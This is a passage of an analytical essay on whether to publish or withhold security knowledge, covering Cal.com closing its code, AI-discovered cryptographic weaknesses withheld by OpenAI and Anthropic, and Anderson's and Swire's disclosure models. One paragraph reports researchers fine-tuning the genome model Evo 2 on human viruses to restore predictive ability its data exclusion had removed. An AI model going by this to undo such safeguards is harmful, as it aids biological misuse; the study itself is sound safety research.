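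Discourse suspected that Cal.com's real reasons were commercial. A competitor can copy open code and sell the same service at half the price, and investors may ask why a company gives its product away. Discourse offered no evidence that this was true of Cal.com.

Strix's *Open Source Isn't Dead* (2026) argues that closing Cal.com's code would fail to protect users because AI agents can test a live service without its code. Strix makes an open-source AI tool that searches for vulnerabilities, and it had spent the previous few weeks reporting flaws to Cal.com. It praised Cal.com's engineers and believed that they sincerely wanted to protect users. It recommended having an AI agent attack every proposed change before the change goes live. Strix sells this kind of testing, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

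Strix also said that some of the flaws it had reported were still unpatched. This makes Pumfleet's decision easier to understand, since his announcement had named no particular flaw. If an outside firm's AI had just found several flaws in the product, others could find them too. Closing the code until the patches were ready might have helped if Strix had found the flaws by reading the code, but would have helped much less if it had found them by testing the live service. Strix did not say which. Either way, the flaws were a reason to close the code for weeks, but Cal.com set no end date.

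Another argument for openness is that it reduces what a company must spend on finding flaws. Willison (2026) cited Drew Breunig's observation that, in the AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview, spending more on computing kept producing better results. If that continues, defenders have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers do. Perkins, explaining why the software company Unkey was staying open source, argued that a closed company has to pay for all the searching itself, whereas researchers, curious developers and rival AI scanners check public code for free. He called this "a shared defense budget", but accepted that public code gives attackers a head start and that the shared budget helps only a company that can release fixes quickly.

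### Who looks and who repairs

The best reply from people who favour closure is that defenders gain from openness only if somebody friendly reads the code and somebody else fixes the flaws they find, and many public bodies can't count on either. The Planning Inspectorate's login credentials, for example, were public for 18 months before a researcher reported them. Linux and Discourse attract outside reviewers because thousands of organisations depend on them, but a hospital's tool for managing clinic times may attract none.

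NHS England may have been concerned about maintenance before Mythos Preview existed. When it removed its open-source policy pages in December 2025, a source working with the organisation told Digital Health News that NHS England did not believe it had the capacity to maintain open-source software. But a spokesperson said the pages were out of date and had been removed in a routine clean-up.

A rough calculation shows why capacity matters so much. Suppose that in any week an attacker has a chance *a* of finding a particular flaw and a friendly person has a chance *f*, and that repair takes *R* weeks after the friendly person reports it. The chance that the repair comes first is then roughly

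*f* / (*a* + *f*) × (1 − *a*)ᴿ.

The first part is the chance that the friendly person finds the flaw before the attacker does, and the second is the chance that the attacker still hasn't found it when the patch is ready. To use invented figures, suppose that publishing the code doubles *a* from 1% to 2%. Suppose also that the institution's own staff have a 1% chance of finding the flaw each week, and that outside readers of public code, if there are any, raise this to 4%.

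| Situation | Repaired first, code public | Repaired first, code private |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders look, repair takes 1 week | 65% | 50% |
| Outsiders look, repair takes 52 weeks | 23% | 30% |
| No outsiders look, repair takes 1 week | 33% | 50% |

With these numbers, openness is safer only when outsiders look for flaws and repairs are quick. Different numbers would change how much outsiders must look and how quick repairs must be, but a team that takes a year to install a patch gets much less from outside reports than Discourse, which can patch every forum it hosts within hours. AI may not solve this problem, because it makes searching for flaws so easy that a small team may receive more reports than it can handle. Discourse paused cash rewards for reported flaws because AI had led to so many reports that it was hard to judge them fairly.

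GDS anticipated this reply. Its guidance sets a minimum standard for public code, including a named owner, a monitored address for reports of flaws, automatic scanning and agreed deadlines for patches. If a team can't meet it, GDS wants the team's leaders to provide the staff, perhaps shared with other teams, or shut the system down. GDS doesn't accept making the code private as a substitute, because a service that nobody can patch is dangerous whether or not its code is public.

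This is hard to fault as a long-term policy. In the table, when repair takes a year, the attacker wins 70% of the time even against private code, so faster repair helps much more than closing the repository. But the policy leaves a gap in the short term. A hospital can't retire a booking service that patients still need, and hiring programmers takes months. GDS accepted that source code helps attackers most where maintenance is weak, yet it allowed exceptions to openness only for systems that already meet the minimum standard. It did not explain what a team should do with a weak system's public code until it has the staff to fix it.

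GDS also did not offer money for the extra staff, and it has limited power to insist. Kimmich and John noted that NHS England has considerable independence from central government on digital matters, and argued that good policies fail when nobody enforces them. They pointed to a US requirement that federal agencies obtain written assurances of secure development from their software suppliers. The US government dropped that requirement in January 2026, calling it burdensome.

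## The case for withholding particular findings

The Government Digital Service wanted departments to keep publishing code, but its guidance barred passwords and keys from every repository. Many people who favour openness accept such exceptions. They think institutions should publish most of what they know but withhold a particular finding while the people it endangers protect themselves.

Suppose a researcher discovers how to forge logins for any service that uses a certain free login library. Thousands of services use it, including a hospital's booking service, and a safer library already exists. If the researcher tells everyone to switch but keeps the method private, the hospital can still protect its patients, because its programmers can switch libraries without knowing how the forgery works, whereas an attacker needs the method to forge a login. The argument for withholding depends on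 this difference, so it fails if the hospital can't act without the details or if attackers will soon discover the method themselves.

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic withheld findings of roughly this kind about the encryption that protects much of the internet.

### How a mathematical result can weaken encryption

When a patient opens the booking service, the browser and the hospital's server have to agree on a secret key even though someone may be listening. They use public-key cryptography, in which each side publishes one number and keeps a related number private. An eavesdropper has to solve a very hard mathematical problem to find the private number. In RSA, one of the oldest such systems, the problem is to find the two large prime numbers whose product is the public number. Elliptic-curve cryptography, also common on the web, relies on a different problem.

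A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, but nobody has built one. The US standards agency NIST has published replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, that rely on other problems. But a mathematician or an AI model might also find a shortcut that works on ordinary computers. Every organisation would then have to replace the algorithm itself, rather than patch a faulty line of code, in its servers, phones and other equipment, which can take years.

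### The announcements of 2–5 December

Rumours that AI had broken encryption were already circulating in late November. On the 29th, Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break.

On 2 December the NSA, the US code-breaking agency, told the owners of national security systems, which hold classified and military information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA revealed that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. It wrote that these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, were "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

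The same day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office issued a calmer joint statement, saying the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, noted that the NSA had not identified the companies or the algorithms. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the call to upgrade. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

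On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in current use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he said would remain "the domain of national security".

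In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said their researchers had separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models, promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the statement confirmed a Financial Times report from two days earlier.

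The public still knew little about the weaknesses. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) noted that nobody had explained whether the weaknesses broke the affected algorithms or only undermined some of the assumptions behind them.

| Question | Official public answer by 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
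| When? | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld |
| Which algorithms do they affect? | Some in current use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards; names withheld |
| How does the attack work? | Withheld |
| Does it break the algorithms completely? | No answer |
| Does it need a quantum computer? | No answer |
| Did both companies find the same weakness? | No answer |
| What should organisations do? | Move to post-quantum cryptography quickly |

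### A significant threat that is not immediate

The two US statements of 2 December seem to contradict each other. The next day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to upgrade quickly.

The statements are compatible because they addressed different audiences. The NSA's notice was for people who run classified systems, whose likely attackers are foreign states. A state can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, and the NSA said that adversaries were already collecting them. Some equipment is also hard or impossible to update, so buying the wrong model this year creates a problem that lasts as long as the equipment. "Immediately" described how soon owners should act. They already had a deadline of 1 January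 under existing rules (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), so the discoveries were not the only reason for urgency.

The three-agency statement was meant to reassure the public. A hypothetical attack that cost a government $100 million per target would be a serious problem for a defence ministry but no immediate problem for someone checking a bank balance. That would fit Whitehouse's remark about national security, but so would other possibilities. A threat that was immediate but limited to a few targets would not be "immediate and widespread", and neither would one that could affect everybody in a year. Outsiders could not tell which of these the agencies had in mind, because the agencies offering reassurance were also withholding the details.

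### Whether defenders could act without the details

Withholding makes the most sense when defenders already have a remedy, and here they did. NIST had been publishing post-quantum standards since 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic said these rely on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. An IT manager can install post-quantum encryption without knowing how the attack works. Whitehouse estimated that it already protected about 70% of UK internet traffic, and said that people whose devices update automatically would get the upgrade without doing anything.

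However, a manager with limited time needs to know what to replace first. Suppose the hospital uses RSA to check that software updates are genuine and elliptic curves to protect patients' connections. If only elliptic curves are weak, the hospital should start with the connections. If it doesn't know which algorithms are weak, it has to guess or replace everything at once. Soghoian (2026) warned in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a rushed migration would cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems down.

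Good instructions also reveal part of the secret. The NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies widely use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the guidance did not describe any of them as broken, and that none was approved for national security systems anyway. But Soghoian recounts that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptographic library, inferred from the flagged algorithms that the hidden discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a source had told him that one of these curves was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more broadly than most people do. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were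 affected.

None of this is confirmed. If Valsorda is right, a capable attacker could have made the same inference, while the hospital still had no official answer to help it plan. That would be a reason to name the algorithm and withhold only the method. Officials could reply that confirmation would lead every rival laboratory to direct its models at the same algorithm. Even a vague warning has some of this effect, because rivals learn from it that there is something to find.

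Silence also caused harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin plunged as investors tried to interpret the warnings, and that by 5 December a US official was telling the public not to hoard food. The government and the companies coordinated their statements that day to avoid adding to the confusion. They could probably have prevented some of that confusion by coordinating on 2 December, without revealing anything about the attack.

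Withholding the method also protects messages that have already been intercepted, which no upgrade can do. Messages that an adversary recorded in 2026 will still have the old encryption after the whole internet has moved to the new kind. If OpenAI and Anthropic published the method in 2031, anyone who had kept those recordings and could afford the attack would be able to read them. A patient's psychiatric history would still be sensitive then. This is a reason to keep a cryptographic method secret for longer than an ordinary software flaw, which usually stops being dangerous once everyone has the patch. The same argument could justify secrecy for decades, and the joint statement set no date for publishing anything.

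### What publication looked like for the lattice papers

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published other cryptographic findings in full. They concern lattices, which underlie several of NIST's post-quantum standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a spot slightly off the grid is extremely hard without a private description of the grid. Some systems use structured lattices, which repeat a pattern. The repetition improves efficiency, but an attacker may be able to exploit it.

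Anthropic's main result was a quantum algorithm that does so. For a fixed number of repeating blocks, each of size *n*, the number of steps grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, which is much slower than cryptographers had expected. When *n* doubles from 256 to 512, for example, *n* raised to the power log₂ *n* goes from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while 2 raised to the power *n* goes from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Making the blocks larger therefore adds much less security than people had thought.

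These figures illustrate growth, and the attack itself would take vastly more computation. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), outside cryptographers estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of NIST's standards. The standards also increase security by adding blocks while keeping *n* at 256, so the improvement does not directly apply to them. The group expected the attack to improve but recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography.

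GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) describes a group of 21 members that offered to advise researchers on how to disclose an advance and reach the people it affects. Anthropic gave the results to "several" members on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and also showed the results to the US government in advance. In those two weeks, the members could work out what the attack meant for the standards and what it would cost, with AI models helping to optimise it.

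The Cryptography Incident Review Group did not report checking the proofs line by line, but this matters little because a computer has verified each step using the Lean language. Anthropic's claim that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers was harder to check, and the group attributed it to Anthropic. Nobody can judge how reassuring a failed search is without knowing how hard the searchers tried, so the group asked AI developers to share what they had attempted, which systems they had failed to break, and how much effort they had spent on each.

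Anthropic thus published a result that nobody could use and withheld one that affected encryption in current use. We would expect this from a company that considers each finding separately, and it is more discriminating than making every repository private. Publishing the lattice papers carried little risk, so their release is not evidence that Anthropic should have published the other findings. But it does show that outside experts can assess a result before its release and explain its importance in public. A similar panel could examine the withheld findings in confidence and publish only a judgement of how serious they are. Soghoian understood that the people who knew the details had promised secrecy. If any of them were independent cryptographers, they had not yet given the public their opinion.

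### Influenza papers and pathogen data

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011 but had no replacement to switch to. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely spread from person to person. In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Nature* and *Science* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

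The board's plan depended on giving the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, for example to recognise dangerous mutations in farm samples, but officials could not find a practical way to do this. In March 2012 the board looked at revised papers and new information, including Fouchier's clarification that the ferrets infected through the air had not died from the virus. It then backed full publication, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for the main findings of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within a few months.

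Supporters of withholding can point out that the delay gave governments time to consider the risks, and that flu researchers paused such experiments for about a year. But the case also shows how easily partial secrecy can fail. Two teams had reached similar results, and Fouchier had described his at a conference before the dispute began. Some defenders also needed the details that the board wanted to remove, because a laboratory cannot look for a dangerous mutation without knowing which one it is. A hospital, by contrast, can install new encryption without seeing the attack.

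More recent proposals would restrict the data from which AI models learn. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world. They left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, so the model made poor predictions about those viruses. But anyone could download the model and train it further on public virus sequences. Black, Hanke and colleagues tested this in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) by training Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans. It regained some ability to predict which mutations help the Covid virus escape immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

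That is a small gain, so the omission still made misuse harder, but only as long as nobody put the data back. In February 2026, researchers including Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed a scale of "biosecurity data levels" in *Science*. Most biological data would stay open, but access would become stricter for data that could best teach a model how to make a virus more dangerous, such as measurements linking particular mutations to how easily a virus spreads. The proposal makes most sense for unpublished experiments because, as with the NHS's repositories, an institution gains less by restricting data that others have already copied. Vaccine researchers may also need the same measurements as an attacker.

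### Limiting a model and limiting knowledge

Restricting the use of a model does not hide the findings it has already produced. If a hospital stops its programmers from using an AI scanner, they can still read last week's results. If it instead locks the results away but leaves the scanner available, anyone can run the scan again. An argument for restricting a model may therefore be a poor argument for withholding its findings, and vice versa.

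In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text. It published a paper describing the model but at first released only a small version, because it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one in November. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had built and released a copy of the full model using about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

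We can't tell whether the delay prevented harm or whether there was little harm to prevent. The copy does show that withholding a model offers only months of protection if the method is public and the cost is modest. A leading model now costs far more to train, so fewer people could copy one, but rival developers can still build their own.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was already available only to selected users because of its hacking ability, while Fable 5 was a limited version that Anthropic had released widely. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, the directive came ten days after President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for vetting advanced models before release. Anthropic switched both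 models off for all customers to comply, but said the government's concern about a potential security issue did not warrant the order.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the restriction. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They argued that attackers could use something else, while defenders would lose one of their best tools. Many signatories used AI models for security work and so had an interest in keeping access, but their argument did not depend on that interest, and it is hard to answer if comparable models really were available. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that by 27 June the government had allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to selected organisations.

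The letter's argument does not easily apply to the cryptographic findings. A hospital that loses an AI scanner may leave flaws unrepaired, but it can replace elliptic curves without ever learning how to attack them. The government therefore had a better case for keeping the December findings secret than for the June directive, at least if nobody else was about to find the same weaknesses.

By December officials were also trying to control the research itself. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cited two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was considering security clearances for sensitive work, limits on what customers could do with commercial models, and a "first look" at significant findings. OpenAI's chief executive,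 Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. Soghoian told Reuters the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

Pausing research is much harder to defend than withholding its results. OpenAI and Anthropic argued in their joint statement that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If they are right, a pause that keeps researchers from discovering an attack also deprives defenders of early warning. One of the sources told Reuters that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The best argument for a short pause is that every new finding is another secret that someone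 could steal or leak, and that the companies needed time to improve their security. That could justify pausing until the security was in place, but not indefinitely.

### How soon someone else finds it

Keeping a finding secret protects people only until someone hostile makes the same discovery. In 2017, well before AI models could find software flaws, two studies tried to measure how often different people discover the same one. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 exploits for previously unknown flaws and estimated that outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, phones and other software and found that two or more people had independently discovered 15% to 20% of them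 within a year.

The estimates differ partly because the studies counted different things. Ablon and Bogart started from a private collection of flaws and counted only rediscoveries that became public. Herr and colleagues looked for duplicate reports in popular software, where many people search for flaws and some companies pay for them. Neither study could count flaws that a spy agency rediscovered and kept secret. Both figures may therefore underestimate how often anyone rediscovers a flaw, though most people who do may be harmless.

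AI probably raises the rate, because a model can repeat the same search cheaply. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model part of the Linux kernel containing a flaw he had already found himself. The model found it in 8 of 100 runs, so 30 runs would give a 92% chance of finding it at least once. With much more code to read, the model found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but about 230 runs would still give a 90% chance. An attacker would also have to sort the real flaw from many false alarms, and Heelan had made the task easier by choosing which code to show the model. Even so, someone who can afford hundreds of runs may find a flaw that a single run would probably miss.

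Some evidence, however, suggests that one company's model might miss flaws that another's found. Bailey Pumfleet of Cal.com complained that each AI security scanner found different flaws. But Heelan's results suggest that each scan may have turned up only a small sample of the flaws that tool could find.

The December findings are the most worrying evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses had always existed, so mathematicians had studied the affected systems for years without publicly reporting them. Researchers at the two companies then found weaknesses separately, apparently within months of each other. If they found the same one, it was already easy to rediscover for anyone with a comparable model. If they found different ones, we know less about how long either would stay hidden, but there may be more for a third laboratory to find. The lattice research raises a similar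 concern. The Cryptography Incident Review Group mentioned a separate set of recent attacks on structured lattices. These attacks use a mathematical result from OpenAI and need no quantum computer, so two companies' work had led to attacks on the same kind of system by different routes.

The AI Security Institute found only a short lag between closed and freely downloadable models on cyber tasks, so rivals may soon catch up in general ability. They may take longer to find a new attack on encryption, because that may be much harder than those tasks and because unreleased models are ahead of the closed ones the Institute compared. But a rival can spend more on the search now that it knows a discovery is possible.

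The value of withholding then depends on how fast defenders move. If the chance that someone else finds the weakness is *r* every year, the chance that nobody has found it after *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. OpenAI and Anthropic planned to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, within about seven months. Britain's timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, or about four years. The table uses the two older estimates of *r* and an invented figure of 70% for a world with many capable models.

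| Chance of rediscovery per year | Still secret after 7 months | Still secret after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 97% | 79% |
| 20% | 88% | 41% |
| 70% | 50% | Under 1% |

The older figures describe software flaws, and nobody has measured the equivalent for weaknesses in mathematics. But if the true figure is near 70%, an organisation that upgrades as quickly as OpenAI and Anthropic plan to has about an even chance of finishing before someone else finds the weakness. One that waits until 2030 should assume that someone else will have found it by then. Britain had not changed its timetable when Whitehouse spoke, and the US government's June order gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish.

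## The view that openness helps attackers and defenders equally

Access to source code may help attackers and defenders equally, though supporters of closure think it helps attackers more and supporters of openness think it helps defenders more. In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under the usual assumptions about how testing improves software, anything that makes flaws easier to find helps both sides equally. He meant the result as a starting point for working out what favors one side in a particular case, but some readers took him to be claiming that open software is never safer than closed software.

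### Why the two effects cancel

Programmers testing a large program find the obvious flaws first. A flaw that shows up about once in ten minutes of testing will probably be gone within the hour, while one that shows up once in a million hours may survive for decades. As testing continues, the remaining flaws are rarer and the next one takes longer to find.

In Anderson's model, after *t* hours of testing and repair, further searching finds flaws at a rate of about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with, so doubling the testing time halves the rate.

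To see where this comes from, take a flaw that testing hits at a rate of ε per hour. The chance that it survives *t* hours is e^(−ε*t*), so it adds ε × e^(−ε*t*) to the remaining rate. Anderson's formula corresponds to a program whose flaws are spread evenly across the scales of rarity, with as many that show up once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours as once in 10,000 to 100,000. In mathematical terms, the density of flaws at rate ε is *K*/ε. Adding up all the flaws gives

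∫ ε × (*K*/ε) × e^(−ε*t*) dε = *K* ∫ e^(−ε*t*) dε = *K*/*t*.

Now suppose that publishing the code makes flaws λ times easier to find. An attacker gets through λ times as much searching in an hour. But the defenders also searched λ times as thoroughly during their *t* hours, which leaves a rate of only *K*/(λ*t*) for each old-style hour of search. The attacker's rate is therefore

λ × *K*/(λ*t*) = *K*/*t*,

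the same as if the code had been closed all along. If λ is 5, each hour of attack is worth five, but 1,000 hours of past testing are worth 5,000.

*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson's fuller version of the argument, lists what the result assumes. The program must have enough flaws for averages to be meaningful, the flaws must be independent and statistically alike, people must find them at random, and somebody must fix each one as soon as it is found. A small NHS tool for managing clinic times may fail the first condition, because what happens to a program with only six flaws depends largely on luck.

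The λs also cancel only if the defenders did their past testing under the same conditions that the attackers now have. The result applies to a settled state, and Anderson warned that it can fail during a sudden change. The arrival of a much better AI model is such a change.

### A sudden gain in tools

Suppose *K* is 1 and the hospital's programmers have tested the booking service for 1,000 hours. An attacker finds a usable flaw at a rate of 0.001 per hour. If a new AI model makes attackers ten times faster, the rate rises to 0.01 per hour, because the defenders did all their testing with the old tools and nothing offsets the gain.

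The defenders get the model on the same day, and each hour of their testing now counts for ten. After *h* hours the rate is

10 / (1,000 + 10*h*),

which is back to 0.001 when *h* is 900. If the tools run day and night, this takes just over five weeks. A bigger jump would hardly lengthen the recovery. With tools a hundred times faster it would take 990 hours, because the defenders speed up too. But the danger is concentrated at the start. Attackers can expect to find 2.3 flaws over the 900 hours, half of them in the first 216.

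Suppose instead that the hospital closes its repository on the first day, and that attackers without the source code work at half speed. The staff still have the code, so if they were doing all the testing anyway, closing the repository halves the rate to 5/(1,000 + 10*h*), and the rate returns to 0.001 after only 400 hours.

However, closure drives away any outsiders who were helping with the testing. If they did half of the testing, the rate becomes 5/(1,000 + 5*h*), and if they did four-fifths, it becomes 5/(1,000 + 2*h*). The table gives the rates per 1,000 hours.

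| Hours since the new model | Code stays public | Closed, no testing lost | Closed, half of testing lost | Closed, four-fifths of testing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 900 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Flaws attackers find in 900 hours | 2.30 | 1.15 | 1.70 | 2.57 |

Temporary closure works best when no testing is lost. It then halves the number of flaws that attackers find while the danger is greatest. When the hospital reopens the code after 900 hours, the rate is 1 per 1,000 hours, the same as if the code had stayed public.

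When half the testing is lost, closure slows both sides equally, and the rate drifts back towards the open one, as we would expect from Anderson's result. This closure looks better in the table than it is, because the table stops just before the code reopens. Attackers then return to full speed against a service that has had the equivalent of 5,500 hours of testing instead of 10,000, and the rate jumps to 1.8. By 5,000 hours, about seven months after the new model arrived, the closure would have prevented less than a tenth of a flaw in total. When four-fifths of the testing is lost, closure becomes more dangerous than staying open after 167 hours.

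What the staff do during the closure matters even more. If they keep using their old tools, the rate after 900 hours is 2.6, compared with 1 for a hospital that left its code public and used the new model. The case for temporary closure therefore depends on staff searching the code hard while it is closed, and it is strongest for code that outsiders rarely read.

The example favors closure by assuming that it halves the attackers' speed. Closure may not slow them at all if they already have a copy of the code. The example also assumes a single jump in capability. If a better model arrives every few months, defenders may face the next jump before they have recovered from the last, and an institution that closes its code at each jump may never reopen it.

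### What tips the balance

Anderson described many other ways real software departs from the ideal. One is that companies are slow to fix flaws, which makes outside reports less useful. According to a study from the 1980s, IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time someone reported them. Anderson once gave a company nine months to fix a flaw before he published it, and the company spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame.

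Source code also lets an attacker see which parts of a program are new, and experienced testers know that most flaws are in new code. An institution worried about this could publish each change a few weeks late and leave the rest of its code open.

A system with related flaws can fail all at once. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had paid attention to the obscure designs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. Obscurity seems to have protected the processors until then, but it also meant that nobody had found and fixed the flaws before the attacks were published.

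Other differences favour openness. Programmers may write more carefully if they know strangers will read their work, which lowers *K*, and users of open software may report problems more usefully. In the early 2000s Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If reliability depended only on hours of use, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. Openness may explain why Linux did as well, but so may differences in the two systems' programmers, their users and how much attackers wanted to break each system.

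For some software, neither openness nor secrecy helps much. Anderson imagined a program with a million flaws, each showing up once in a billion hours. An attacker needs only one flaw and should find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will remove about 1,000 flaws, with roughly one chance in a thousand that the attacker's is among them. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, had concluded that disclosing and fixing such flaws might do more harm than good, because the patched program is hardly any safer, while anyone who hasn't installed the patch becomes an easy target. But his argument depends on flaws being so numerous that two people rarely find the same one, and the evidence suggests that people often do.

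Anderson wanted someone to study a program that had split into an open and a closed version. Cal.com's private product and the public Cal.diy now come close to such a pair. The comparison would be imperfect, because the company rewrote the most sensitive parts of the private version and attackers have more to gain from breaking into that version, which holds customers' data.

### When hiding a defence works

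Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security in the Clinton White House, heard from programmers that there is no security through obscurity and from soldiers that loose lips sink ships. He wanted to know when each was right. His 2004 article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, summarised on Cybersecurity Wiki under the same title, compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Open-source programmers are right to publish when disclosure helps mainly defenders, and the military is right to keep quiet when it helps mainly attackers. Information that helps both a great deal may be worth sharing with selected people, while disclosing information that is already public does little for either.

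An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), explains the difference with a pit covered in leaves. The pit may well catch the first intruder, but if that intruder survives and tells the others, it won't catch anyone else. How well hiding works depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and whether they share it. On all three counts, computers are usually worse places to hide things than battlefields. An attempt takes almost no effort, and one person's discovery can reach thousands of others within the hour.

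Secrecy protects a defender for longer if the defender regularly changes what is secret. Secrecy also works well for surveillance, because an intruder who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing about it. This supports the usual practice of keeping alarm settings out of public repositories.

Dave Aitel, who ran a security company, thought Swire had misunderstood how people attack software. Swire had suggested that a program could defend itself by freezing when someone tampered with it. Aitel (2004) pointed out in *Security & Obscurity* that a researcher with a copy of the program can reset it and try again. Swire replied that this supported his point about repeated attacks, and that an attacker can't always do the same with software running on someone else's system. Aitel accepted that web applications were one of the few exceptions. That exception matters much more now that hospitals and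 companies run so much of their software as web services.

It is also hard to know how much attackers learn. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) warned that defenders who underestimate this, for example by assuming that attackers will need weeks to work something out, will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that it was often hard to estimate. AI makes old estimates especially unreliable, because a model may extract more information from the same error message than a person would.

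### When publishing research helps misuse

In 2019, people on both sides of the argument over GPT-2 borrowed ideas from software security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and one of the graduates who copied the model objected that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that such comparisons could mislead, because a policy that suits software flaws may not suit AI research.

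Shevlane and Dafoe first considered what attackers gain from publication. It makes little difference to people who would have made the discovery anyway or who can't use it. It most helps those in between, who are in what they called a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A capable AI model probably moves both edges of this zone. People with little skill can ask it to turn a published description into a working attack, while skilled attackers can use it to make the discovery themselves.

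Defenders gain from publication if it draws more people into looking for a solution, if a solution exists, and if the solution is easy to spread. Software flaws generally meet all three conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and many devices install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore thought it reasonable to publish most software flaws once the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

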